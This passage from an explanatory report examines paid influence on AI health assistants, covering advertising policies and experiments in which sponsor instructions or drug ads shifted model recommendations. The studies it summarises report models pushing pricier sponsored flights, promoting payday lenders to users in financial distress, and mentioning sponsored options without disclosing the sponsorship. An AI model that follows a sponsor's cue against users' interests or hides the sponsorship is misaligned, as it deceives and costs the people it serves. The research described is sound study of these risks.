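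Health advertisers need OpenAI's approval, which it gives case by case and, with few exceptions, only in the United States. The permitted categories include dietary supplements, medical tests, consumer medical devices, health insurance, hospitals and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures. They also include "disease awareness campaigns", but not prescription drugs. A drug maker can use such a campaign to send patients to their doctors without naming its product. Since September OpenAI has also reserved the right to refuse ads that conflict with its own business interests or competitive position.

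Other companies have made different choices. Qiu and Mei collected their official statements as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Advertising or shopping feature | Stated position on paid influence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer | Ads do not influence answers |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | None listed |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a sentence linking them to the conversation | None listed |
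| Meta AI | Help with shopping; conversations may shape ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms | None listed |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
| Claude | No ads | Advertisers do not influence answers, and there are no unsolicited product placements |

"None listed" means only that Qiu and Mei's table gives no such promise. The company may have made one elsewhere. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctions space inside the text of its answers. ChatGPT's advertisers bid for a slot separate from the answer and pay for views or clicks. OpenAI picks the winner partly by how well the ad fits the conversation.

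### Assistants that belong to a seller

A clinic group, pharmacy or telehealth company can profit from its assistant without selling advertising, because the assistant can send patients to the company's own services. Wójcik and colleagues describe an unnamed corporate group that combines primary care, online consultations, prescriptions for weight-loss drugs and a pharmacy with same-day or next-day delivery. A promise about advertisers would not cover this group's main conflict of interest, because the company that runs the service also profits from the sale.

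The group states that its clinicians send prescriptions to whichever pharmacy the patient chooses. This is a useful safeguard, and patients can test it by choosing another pharmacy. But the assistant could still suggest prescriptions more readily than it would if the group sold no drugs.

Wójcik and colleagues cite research from ordinary medicine that links hospitals' ownership of doctors' practices to changes in referrals and spending. But they also cite a study of Amazon's marketplaces that found almost no favouring of the company's own products. They hypothesise that an assistant will favour in-house services more where the company's income depends on purchases, and say nobody has tested this in health. The authors include staff of LUX MED, a Polish healthcare company, so they have some stake in how people judge integrated services.

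A drug maker's own assistant has the same conflict of interest in a simpler form. The patient at least knows who is behind the advice if the assistant carries the company's name, but may not if it carries the name of a patient group or a disease campaign.

### What an outsider can check

OpenEvidence (2024) makes the broadest promise. In its policy, the company says that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to influence" its answers, that answers and ads come from "fully unconnected systems", and that ads are clearly marked.

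Anyone with access can use a screenshot to check whether an ad is labeled and set apart from the answer. The policy makes this harder to judge by allowing "native advertisements", ads that imitate the content around them.

The claim that the systems are unconnected differs from the others because it describes software that outsiders cannot see. It also cannot be literally true if the ads match the doctor's question, because the advertising system must then receive some information about the topic. The policy allows contextual advertising, and EMARKETER reports that ads appear beside relevant content. The company presumably means that nothing passes from the ads to the answers, but users could not tell from the screen whether that is true.

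Even collecting answers is difficult. A Canadian health librarian could not log in without a medical licence, according to UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*. Martyniuk and McNeil found a limited version open to everyone, with a weekly cap on questions. They used a registered account to ask about cervical screening in April 2026 and again in May, and the number of references rose from 13 to 23. New research, a software update or chance could explain the change. An outsider looking for a sponsor's influence would need many more than two answers, and the cap makes them harder to collect.

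The word "never" is also weaker than it looks, because the same policy lets the company change it at any time at its sole discretion. The policy is dated 12 August 2024, and Martyniuk and McNeil found that date still on it in April 2026. That stability is mildly reassuring, but the policy predates most of the company's growth and gives no sign that an independent auditor has examined the separation.

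OpenAI makes a similar promise about ChatGPT, and adds that it does not give users' conversations to advertisers. ChatGPT is somewhat easier to test, because anyone can open an account and the more expensive plans carry no ads, so testers could put the same health questions to a free account and a paid one. Any difference in the answers would be hard to interpret, though, since the two plans may use different models. Testers could also look for ads in conversations where the rules forbid them. OpenAI relies mostly on automated review and concedes that a forbidden ad may occasionally get through, though only OpenAI can count how often this happens. A single example would therefore not prove that the company allows such ads deliberately.

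Both companies' promises are about advertisers, but not every sponsor is an advertiser. Purdue's contract with Practice Fusion, for example, was not for advertising. OpenEvidence describes its information as "fully unbiased", which would rule out such a deal, but this claim is much vaguer than its promise about advertisers. A stronger promise would cover any payment or ownership interest, however it is labeled, and would allow an independent reviewer to inspect the instructions and search settings.

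### The case for advertising and the case against it

Advertising pays for access. A doctor employed by a large teaching hospital usually gets UpToDate or a similar tool through work, but a doctor in a two-person practice may have to buy it. The New York Times reported that doctors in small practices, especially rural ones, had been won over by the technology. One of them, Ben Long of Corinth, Mississippi, described himself as an AI sceptic but came to treat OpenEvidence as "a consultant, a thought partner".

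Nina Singh, a physician, and Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, accept this benefit in a June 2026 Viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to a summary on Populer, they argue that targeted ads can still influence clinicians, especially when the ads are frequent and appear next to related clinical questions. Subscriptions would reduce the risk but shut out some doctors whose institutions do not subscribe. They therefore ask for clear labels, a firm separation between ads and answers, oversight by health systems and professional bodies, and strict limits on targeting ads based on what a doctor has just asked.

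The last of these safeguards would cost the companies most. A maker of blood thinners will pay far more to reach a doctor who is asking about blood thinners than to reach doctors at random. If a rule forbade that kind of targeting, the ads would be worth less, and a free service might have to show more of them, charge its users or find the money elsewhere. Whether the free tools could survive depends a good deal on how much value the ads would lose, which would have to be measured.

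Medical journals have faced the same problem. The ICMJE advises them that best practice prohibits selling ads "intended to be juxtaposed with editorial content on the same product". A journal can comply by moving an ad to another page, but an assistant that matches ads to questions will tend to show a drug's ad with its answer about that drug, because the same question triggers both. The ICMJE's advice is written for journals and does not bind software companies.

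Ziegelstein (2026), in *Are Physicians Easy Prey?*, quotes this advice and says that some AI tools do what it prohibits. He objects especially to drug ads that appear while a doctor waits for an answer, and to ads in tools that also award continuing medical education credit. OpenEvidence is one such tool. Another review, also titled *OpenEvidence*, says doctors can earn credit by revisiting their earlier questions. Wyeth's supplement also combined a company's messages with educational credit, but there the sponsor had chosen the messages doctors had to learn.

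Ziegelstein's article appeared on the website of EBSCO, which sells DynaMed, a clinical reference tool that competes with OpenEvidence. He ends by telling doctors not to use tools with drug ads because they "have other choices", one of which is DynaMed. The ICMJE's advice does not depend on EBSCO's motives, and Singh and Mello raise a similar concern. Still, EBSCO's commercial interest is a reason to discount the article's conclusion somewhat, as one would discount OpenEvidence's praise of advertising.

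Much of the disagreement is about whether doctors can see an ad and ignore it, and many doctors believe they can. In a survey by DHC Group and Sermo that EMARKETER cites, 45% of doctors were open to drug companies' messages in AI summaries or alerts. In another survey, 83% said they take note when an AI tool contradicts them but make the final decision themselves. Ziegelstein quotes an article on doctors and drug companies that describes this confidence as widespread, and he doubts that it is justified. Both surveys rely on what doctors say about themselves, so they cannot show whether a doctor who has just seen an ad prescribes differently.

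These critics are mainly worried about visible advertising, and their argument would hold even if every answer were impartial. Undisclosed steering would be worse, because doctors can ignore an ad they distrust but can't ignore influence they don't know about. Advertising revenue also gives a company a reason to steer answers. If it depends on a few large drug makers, it could lose money by refusing them a favour, although granting one would risk losing the doctors whose trust it sells. OpenEvidence's users could switch to a rival in an afternoon, which is a real deterrent if they would find out about the steering.

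### The record so far

Wójcik and colleagues found no documented case of a deployed health assistant whose answers a company had secretly changed for a sponsor. They searched medical and computer science databases and official documents, and searched separately for evidence against their own theory. Only five of their sources tested health answers, interfaces or users directly.

*Accuracy of Large Language Model Responses Versus Internet Searches for Common Questions* (Tan, Sng and Lee, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with ordinary search on GLP-1 drugs, and the results favoured the model. The test took place before ChatGPT carried any ads, so it cannot show how an assistant behaves once advertisers pay for it. The other study of commercial patterns gave models 20 invented obesity cases and found that they repeatedly selected branded medicines, but it did not test whether commercial influence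 played any part.

The nearest thing to a real-world case is an audit of AI search engines that Wójcik and colleagues describe. When users asked where to buy particular medicines, the engines sometimes sent them to illegal online pharmacies. In one instance, a safe answer had an unsafe link beneath it. Such referrals could harm patients and benefit the sellers. But the audit did not show that any seller had paid the search company, and the pharmacies may have just been good at getting search engines to list them.

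The lack of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that a case would be likely to come to light. Wójcik and colleagues had no access to some of the main legal and management databases, and academic databases would not be the obvious place to look. In 2018, the results of Practice Fusion's deal with Purdue were appearing on thousands of doctors' screens. A similar search that year would probably have missed the deal, because the proof was in company emails that prosecutors were still collecting.

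The absence of known cases is evidence against secret sponsorship being both common and crude, because an assistant that pushed one brand in every answer would attract complaints from doctors, rival companies and journalists. It is much weaker evidence against sponsorship that shifts recommendations among acceptable drugs by a few percentage points. There has also been little time for cases to emerge. Three and a half years passed between the launch of the opioid alert and the settlement that made its sponsorship public. If a chatbot company had made a similar deal in February 2026, when ChatGPT's first ads appeared, the deal would become public in August 2029 after the same delay.

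## Instructions and advertisements placed before the user's question

There is no documented case of a health assistant working for a hidden sponsor, so the evidence on what a sponsor's instruction could do comes from experiments. Researchers write the system prompt or insert the advertisement themselves, as a deployer would, and count how often the model recommends the sponsored product. The main tests of hidden instructions involved airline tickets, and the main test with medicines used a clearly labelled advertisement.

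### How a mild cue enters the choice

A language model uses everything in its context to compute how likely each possible next word is. If a line near the top of the context favours medicine A, words that lead to A become a little more likely, even when the patient's question gives no reason to prefer it.

Training adds to the effect. Developers fine-tune models on many conversations in which a system prompt sets a role or a rule and the approved answer follows it, because deployers need to rely on their instructions. A pharmacy that tells its assistant to discuss only products in stock wants it to do so in every conversation. Wallace and colleagues, cited in *Just Ask for a Table*, proposed training models to put the system prompt above the user's instructions when the two conflict. This stops users from talking an assistant out of its rules, but it also makes the assistant more likely to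 follow a line that a sponsor has paid for. The model usually cannot tell why the line is there. An instruction to mention A first might come from a secret contract or from a national shortage of B.

The flight experiments used a mild cue, a request to give priority to certain airlines, and left the model free to recommend something else. The cue therefore competed with everything else in the context, such as the price. Ordering the model to recommend the same option every time would only have shown whether it obeys.

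Statisticians often describe this kind of competition with log-odds, a way of writing a probability *p* so that separate influences can simply be added up:

*log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))*

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and smaller probabilities have negative log-odds. If a sponsor raises A's share from 35% to 45%, the log-odds go from −0.62 to −0.20, a push of 0.42. The same push would raise the share of a medicine that the model names in only 1% of answers to about 1.5%. Under this formula, a mild cue changes a medicine's share most when the model was undecided, as it is when several medicines are acceptable. The formula summarises how often a model gives each answer and doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

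### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. In the system prompt, they asked each model to prioritise flights from a few airlines that paid the booking company a commission. A user then asked for help with a trip, and the model had to choose between two flights, of which the sponsored one cost about twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a famous name could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

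Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Two other wordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

The 83% is the rate with the cue present, so the cue's effect is 83% minus the baseline rate without it. That baseline was probably low, because the flight cost twice as much and offered little extra benefit.

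Wu and colleagues also varied how wealthy the user seemed, mostly through details such as occupation. On average, the models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed richer and 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. The gap widened when the models reasoned step by step before answering, mainly because they recommended that flight to richer users more often. Richer travellers get nothing for the extra money, although one could defend the difference on the grounds that overpaying hurts them less. A health assistant that behaved the same way might recommend more expensive treatment to users who mentioned a good job.

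In a further test, the system prompt stated both the user's wealth and the commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the ticket price. Wu and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers:

*log-odds of the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price*

The first term, α, is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. The second makes that recommendation less likely in proportion to the share of the user's wealth that the extra cost would take. If the flights cost $600 and $1,350, the extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of a user with $5,000 but less than half a percent for a user with $200,000. The last term is the company's commission, and β and γ measure how strongly the model responds to the user's loss and the company's gain.

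Most models responded to the user's loss, and fewer responded consistently to the size of the commission. This is mildly encouraging, though models that nearly always recommended the sponsored flight could hardly recommend it more often when the commission rose. The results also suggest that a sponsor would not have to tell the model how much it was paying, because the request for priority accounted for most of the effect.

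Some recommendations made no sense even as sales pitches, because users could not afford the ticket. When users had only enough money for the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. When users could afford neither, the models recommended the expensive one 31.5% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended it to more than nine in ten of the poorer users.

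### Interrupted purchases, missing prices and a harmful loan

In the next test, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored flight in at least some trials, GPT-5.1 in 88% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. Suggesting an alternative can be useful if it is better, but the sponsored flight was much more expensive.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in these answers, but the answers were biased in what they emphasised and left out. Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in about 96% of the answers that mentioned it. Because the sponsors were random, fair descriptions would have favoured the sponsored flight at most half the time. On average, the models left out the price in 21% of answers that mentioned the sponsored flight, though older and weaker models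 accounted for most of these omissions. GPT-3.5 left it out in 92%, Qwen 3 Next in 24%, and Claude 4.5 Opus never.

They left out the sponsorship far more often, in 65% of such answers on average. Another language model judged the answers, and the figure depends heavily on which model is the judge.

The harshest test concerned payday loans, which are short-term loans at very high cost. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote well-known payday lenders when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Read literally, that condition would rarely be met, yet nine of the ten models in this test recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time. The exception was Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never recommended them.

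| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Mentioned an unrequested sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The percentages in the third column are shares of the answers that mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most resistant to the sponsor in the first and last tests, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A company that chose a model for its good behaviour in one test could find that it behaves badly in another. Larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

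The loan result matters for health because it is the only one of these tests in which the sponsored product was likely to hurt the user. A vulnerable person asked for help, and most models relayed the sponsor's offer. The rates may not be the same for a dangerous drug, since developers put a lot of effort into making medical answers safe. But telling the models in the system prompt that the product must benefit the user was not enough protection.

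Wu and colleagues tested how often models recommended a sponsored flight when instructed to act only for the customer, only for the company, or for both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction, though often only partway. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often under almost every version, frequently above 90% of the time even when instructed to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus without extended thinking recommended it less often under all three. An instruction such as "always put the patient first" could therefore reduce sponsor influence, have no effect or increase it, so a deployer would have to test it on its own model.

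### The replication, and a request that removed the effect

In May 2026 Andreas Maier and four colleagues at a German university repeated these experiments in *Just Ask for a Table*. They used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two older OpenAI models from the original experiments. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the other flight, on a comparable schedule, cost $500 to $700. Each rate below comes from 100 trials.

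| Model | Sponsored flight | Sponsored flight when the user asked for a comparison | Payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 73% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 48% | 8% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45% | 1% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 0% | 100% |
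| Magistral Small | 34% | 1% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29% | 0% | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17% | 0% | 79% |

The main finding also held for models that Wu and colleagues had not tested, including two released in 2026. The rates were somewhat lower, and only four of the twelve models recommended the sponsored flight in at least half of the trials. But the loan result was worse than in the original study. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000.

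GPT-3.5 Turbo also recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier users. With a 1% commission, it recommended the flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of users with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rates by no more than seven percentage points.

Maier and colleagues report another match, but it is doubtful. They fitted a similar formula to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and got an intercept (α) of 0.81. They compare this with Wu and colleagues' value for GPT-3.5, which they give as roughly 0.85. If the intercepts are in log-odds, 0.85 means a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.85), or about 70%, before the other terms change it, and 0.81 means about 69%.

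However, the original numbers do not look like log-odds. All of Wu and colleagues' intercepts lie between 0 and 1, and several are exactly 1.00. Claude 4.5 Opus has an intercept of 0.00, and its other two coefficients are also 0.00. As log-odds, these values would mean that the model recommended the sponsored flight half the time to everybody, but with extended thinking it never recommended it to the richer users in the main test. If the published intercepts are probabilities, the original value for GPT-3.5 is about 85%, roughly 16 points above the replication's 69%. The simple rates and the effect of wealth are better evidence for a successful replication, because they do not depend on how the intercept, α, is interpreted.

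Maier and colleagues tested four short requests that users could add to their messages, leaving the system prompt unchanged. When the user told the model to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, the open-weight models' average fell from 46.9% to 3.7%. Asking for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule lowered it to 2.4%. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser worked worst, lowering the average only to 20.1%, and a few models barely changed.

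Asking for a neutral comparison table of every flight worked best, cutting the average rate from 46.9% to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, the rate fell from 53.0% to zero. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer had lowered its rate less, from 45% to 26%.

One sentence from a user asking for a comparison can counteract a sponsor's instruction that ranks above it. The ranking only matters where the two conflict, and a mild request to prioritize a product doesn't forbid comparing it with others. A sponsor that learned users were doing this could pay for a firmer instruction, such as one to leave certain products out of any table. Users would then see a comparison that omits the best option.

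The request for a table also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, which in this experiment was always the one without a sponsor. Asking for the cheapest flight worked nearly as well without a table, so the table itself may have added little. A traveller can reasonably choose by price when the schedules are similar. There is no equally simple rule for a patient to give the model, because choosing between four medicines means weighing the price against side effects, other illnesses and how often to take the drug.

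This work shows that a mild line in a system prompt can shift recommendations a great deal, even when the user loses money as a result. None of it involved medical questions, so how large the shift would be for medicines remains an open question. The newest models in the original study came out in late 2025.

### A drug advertisement before a patient's case

A team led by Mahmud Omar and Girish Nadkarni of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the closest test with medicines in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They showed the model an advertisement, clearly labelled as paid, that described a drug, but neither the advertisement nor any other instruction told the model to favour it. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) calls an answer produced this way, based on both the user's question and sponsored information, a generative advertisement.

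*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a paired test of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Doctors wrote 33 clinical cases, and each model received each case with the same treatment choices, both alone and right after a real drug advertisement. The team analysed 258,559 responses across all the experiments, an average of about 650 for each pairing of a model with a case, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

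In the main experiment, the models chose one of four drugs for a patient. They chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time, compared with 35% for the same drug without an advertisement. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a Swiss doctor's summary of the paper, gives the difference as 12.7 percentage points, slightly more than the rounded rates suggest. Both rates come from the same cases, so the difference is an effect of the advertisement, which changed about one choice in eight.

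The advertisement's effect varied widely between developers. It raised the drug's share by more than 20 points in all three of Google's Gemini models and by 3 to 18 points in OpenAI's models, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The published accounts include no explanation for this difference. Anthropic may have trained its models to discount advertising text more heavily, or the models may have had stronger preferences among the drugs to begin with.

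This order differs from the flight tests, where Gemini 3 Pro was among the models that recommended the sponsored flight least often. With drug advertisements, the Gemini models were the most affected. The studies may have used different Gemini versions, which could explain some of the difference. Price may also explain some of it. The context in the flight tests included the extra cost of the sponsored flight, and Gemini 3 Pro was far less likely to recommend that flight to poorer users. When a model chooses among four acceptable drugs, it may have no equally obvious reason to reject the advertised one.

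In four combinations of model and case, the advertised drug went from 0% of choices to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a tablet for diabetes and heart failure, in a patient with heart failure. Such complete reversals were rare, since twelve models and 33 cases allow up to 396 combinations. Even a mildly persuasive advertisement can cause one. If a model's settings leave little to chance, it can choose the same drug nearly every time even when it scores another almost as highly, and a small change in those scores can then reverse every answer. However persuasive the advertisement was, the effect on patients is the same, because everyone with that condition who asks that model gets the advertiser's drug.

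An advertisement could influence a model's choice simply by naming a drug, or by supplying arguments for it. There is some sign that the arguments have an effect. When the models explained their choice in free text, answers that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4% in the other answers. But an answer that recommends a drug will naturally mention its benefits, and some of these will match the advertisement even if the model ignored it. A fairer comparison is with answers that chose the same drug when there was no advertisement.

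Only 29.9% of the free-text responses mentioned the advertisement. The rate ranged from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models on which the advertisement had no clear effect. The models expressed the same level of confidence whether or not an advertisement was present, so readers could not use confidence to detect its influence either.

Advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Arzneimittelwerbung beeinflusst Therapieempfehlungen von KI-Chatbots* (2026) likewise reports that the shifts did not violate clinical guidelines. This is reassuring, but it is also what one would expect if advertising raised the log-odds of recommending any advertised product by the same amount. A rise from 35% to 47.6% is an increase of 0.52 in log-odds. The same increase would raise the recommendation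 rate of a bad drug from 1% to about 1.7%, a change that a study could easily miss. The models' medical knowledge outweighed this advertisement, but it might not outweigh a stronger influence. The payday loan tests, in which the system prompt explicitly asked for promotion, are a reason not to assume that instructions would be as harmless as these advertisements.

Omar and colleagues put a single advertisement directly into the question and asked one question per conversation. If ChatGPT keeps its advertisements away from the model, as OpenAI says, the 12.7-point result does not apply to those advertisements. A similar effect could occur if a company removed that separation, or if a sponsor's text reached the model by another route. The team did not test specialised medical assistants such as OpenEvidence.

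The models tested were the versions available in February 2026. All three companies have since released newer ones, and no published tests of them have turned up. The best Claude models showed no clear effect, so susceptibility is not inevitable. But later models may not all be as resistant, because newer or larger models sometimes did worse in the flight tests.

Jeannot reports that the study had no funding, while Shryock lists partial support from the US National Institutes of Health. Neither mentions money from a drug or technology company.

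### Whether moving a choice among acceptable drugs does harm

The finding that bad drugs did not clearly gain supports a serious objection to worrying about sponsor influence. If clinical guidance accepts all four medicines, a patient who gets one instead of another still receives good treatment. Without a sponsor, the choice may depend only on how often each name appears in the model's training text. Nobody has shown that 35% was the right share for the advertised drug and 47.6% the wrong one. An advertisement might even bring up a good new medicine that the model would otherwise leave out. A doctor also still has to agree to any prescription drug.

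Omar and colleagues' results do not refute this, because they did not examine whether the changed recommendations affected prescriptions, patients' decisions, costs or health. Any claim of harm must therefore rest on other evidence about how acceptable drugs differ.

Cost is the most predictable difference. A company that holds the patent on an expensive drug has much more to gain from an advertisement than the maker of a cheap generic, whose competitors sell the same substance. If sponsors steer answers, they will tend to steer them towards higher prices. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five models favoured familiar brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, these choices substantially increased spending on medicines. Nobody had paid for those preferences, but the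 result shows that a medically harmless choice can still waste a lot of money.

Side effects are less predictable, because the sponsor's drug may have fewer of them. But "acceptable" is a judgement about a group of patients, and two drugs that work equally well on average can suit different people. For example, one antidepressant may cause weight gain more often, and another may cause insomnia more often. Guidance often leaves such a choice open because the better drug depends on the patient, so the choice still matters.

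Suppose that 1,000 patients ask about a condition, and an advertisement leads 127 of them to take drug A instead of another drug. If A costs $50 a month more, they and their insurers pay an extra $76,200 a year. If A also causes a troublesome side effect in five more patients out of every hundred, about six of the 127 will have it because they took A instead. These prices and risks are invented. The harm to most individuals is small or nil, but the total would be substantial for an assistant with millions of users.

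The strongest reply to the objection is that patients have their own priorities. A lorry driver may care most about staying alert, and someone who dreads injections may accept a less convenient tablet. A sponsor's payment has nothing to do with these priorities. If the model would otherwise have matched its recommendation to what the patient said, a push towards drug A will on average make the match worse, even though every drug on the list is acceptable. If the patient said almost nothing and the model's choice would have been close to arbitrary, the push makes little difference to the match, and the main harm is the extra cost.

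The objection is strongest for a bare question such as "What is a good drug for high blood pressure?" and weakest for a patient who has described their life in detail and believes that the answer reflects it. The people who rely most on the assistant's judgement would also lose the most if sponsors could pay to influence it.

A doctor's agreement protects a patient more against an unsuitable drug than against one that is a slightly worse match. If the patient would like drug A and the doctor sees that it is acceptable, the doctor has little reason to object. Omar also warned that the influence "could be easy to miss" in research and in everyday use, because each answer looks medically sound.

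Jeannot advises doctors to ask the assistant for alternatives and for its reasons, and to be suspicious of a preference with no clinical justification. Asking for alternatives is sensible, but asking for reasons may help less than expected, because a model that favours the advertised drug can repeat a plausible reason from the advertisement. In the flight tests, users did better when they gave the model their own criterion before it chose. A patient could similarly name the two or three things that matter most to them, such as price or drowsiness, and ask how every suitable drug compares on each.

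## Brand preferences in the model's weights, learned or trained in

A language model can favour a product even when its context contains no instruction or advertisement. Most of these preferences probably arose in training without anyone paying for them, but a developer could also create one on purpose through fine-tuning.

### Choosing between products with the same ingredient

The clearest evidence of brand preferences that no sponsor paid for comes from products with the same active ingredient. Once a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell generics, which contain the same ingredient and usually cost much less than the original brand. Apart from differences in form, such as tablet or liquid, there is seldom a medical reason to prefer one of these products over another.

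*Large language models show product name convergence in drug recommendations*, published in *Nature Health* on 26 October 2026, found a preference for familiar brands. Sato, Ueda and colleagues, from Osaka Metropolitan University and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, created more than 177,000 fictional patients with varied demographic and social characteristics, and specified a disease and an active ingredient for each. They then asked five models to name three products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The models were Google's MedGemma and Gemini 3.1 Flash, Meta's Llama 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team analysed about 880,000 answers, according to *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement by JST, the Japanese agency that funded the work.

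Each ingredient appeared in an average of 5.5 approved products, so an even split would have given each product about 18% of the first choices. Instead, a single product received 97.5% on average. The study covered roughly 1,440 patients for each of 123 combinations of disease and ingredient, so a patient's circumstances hardly ever changed the first choice. Wanjek reports that the models also largely agreed with one another. A patient who asked a second chatbot would probably have received the same recommendation.

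The favoured products were mostly brands that ranked high in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages, and they were often not the ones doctors prescribed most. Pace (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi*, adds that the models tended to overlook recently approved medicines and sometimes recommended products that were no longer on sale. Frequent prescribing therefore explains these preferences poorly. A more likely explanation is that people write far more about brands than about any particular company's generic, which often has no name of its own.

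That does not prove that marketing caused the preference. An older brand may have a Wikipedia page and a high search ranking because its maker advertised it, because it was the first drug of its kind, or both. Even if the manufacturer spent heavily to make the name famous, it may have done so long before anyone asked a chatbot about it. The question also required the models to name products. In ordinary use, a chatbot might name only the ingredient and leave the choice of product to the pharmacist.

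The researchers also simulated how costs would change if the models' choices replaced the products in real prescriptions. Wanjek and Pace both report that the annual cost of buying the drugs would rise by $55.6 million, but Wanjek says this is roughly eleven times the original total, and Pace says it is just over 1% of it. JST describes the possible increase as marked, which fits Wanjek's figure better, and Pace's 1% may be an error for 1,000%. If Wanjek is right, the original total was only about $5 million, a tiny part of US spending on medicines. The real increase would also be smaller than the simulated one, because US pharmacists can usually supply a generic when a doctor has prescribed a brand.

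When the researchers told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat towards them but still centred on a few products. In the flight experiments, a request for the cheapest ticket had almost eliminated the sponsor's advantage. But those models had the prices in their context, whereas a model recommending medicines from memory may be unable to identify the cheapest product. Sato and colleagues suggest connecting models to trusted drug information, which would address that weakness.

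A brand that already gets 97.5% of the recommendations has little reason to pay for more. The same increase in log-odds that raises a medicine from 35% to 45% would raise this brand only to 98.3%. Its maker would gain more from persuading the developer to leave the preference unchanged. That kind of influence would be very hard to detect, because the model's answers would not change.

### Brand names and apps in mental health answers

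Matthew Flathers and colleagues found similar but weaker patterns in *Curbside Chatbots*, published in November 2026. They sent 41 models the same mental health cases, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. They used no system prompt, so no deployer's instruction could have produced the results. They searched the answers for three medicines and their best-known brands. Each percentage below is the share of answers naming the drug that used its brand name, with or without the generic name.

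| Medicine and brand | Written for a clinician | Written for a relative | Written for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

A third of the answers to patients and relatives that mentioned lisdexamfetamine used only its brand name, Vyvanse. A patient who reads such an answer may not realise that a generic exists.

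The models may have used brand names with patients because patients recognise them more easily. A doctor might say "Zoloft" for the same reason, without wanting to help its maker. The cases also differed in more than the person asking, since the clinician's version always named the patient's condition while most of the others only described symptoms. And the search counted every mention of a brand, not only recommendations.

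The results for apps are harder to explain as plain language. Asked about apps, models recommended Headspace and Calm, two well-funded meditation apps, in all 19 cases. One of the two was the most frequent recommendation in seven cases, mostly those for which no specialised app exists. Two cases described people who probably needed no treatment, one under ordinary stress and one recently bereaved. Even so, 84% of the answers about apps recommended Headspace for the stressed person, and 84% recommended Calm for the bereaved one.

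The figures were far lower when the user asked what the model would recommend. Headspace appeared in 6.5% of the answers about stress and Calm in 1.1% of those about bereavement. The models rarely mentioned an app unprompted, but when users asked for one, they usually named a well-known one. A company that runs a health assistant could therefore help these two apps just by adding a button that asks "Which app could help me?", even if it has no connection with either.

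Flathers and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause of the pattern. It resembles what companies might achieve by writing web content for AI systems to pick up, but it could equally come from how often the products appear in training text, or from fine-tuning done for some other purpose. They see their audit partly as a record of what models recommended before such marketing matures. The record may already reflect some of that marketing, and it certainly reflects decades of ordinary advertising.

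### How fine-tuning could favour medicine A

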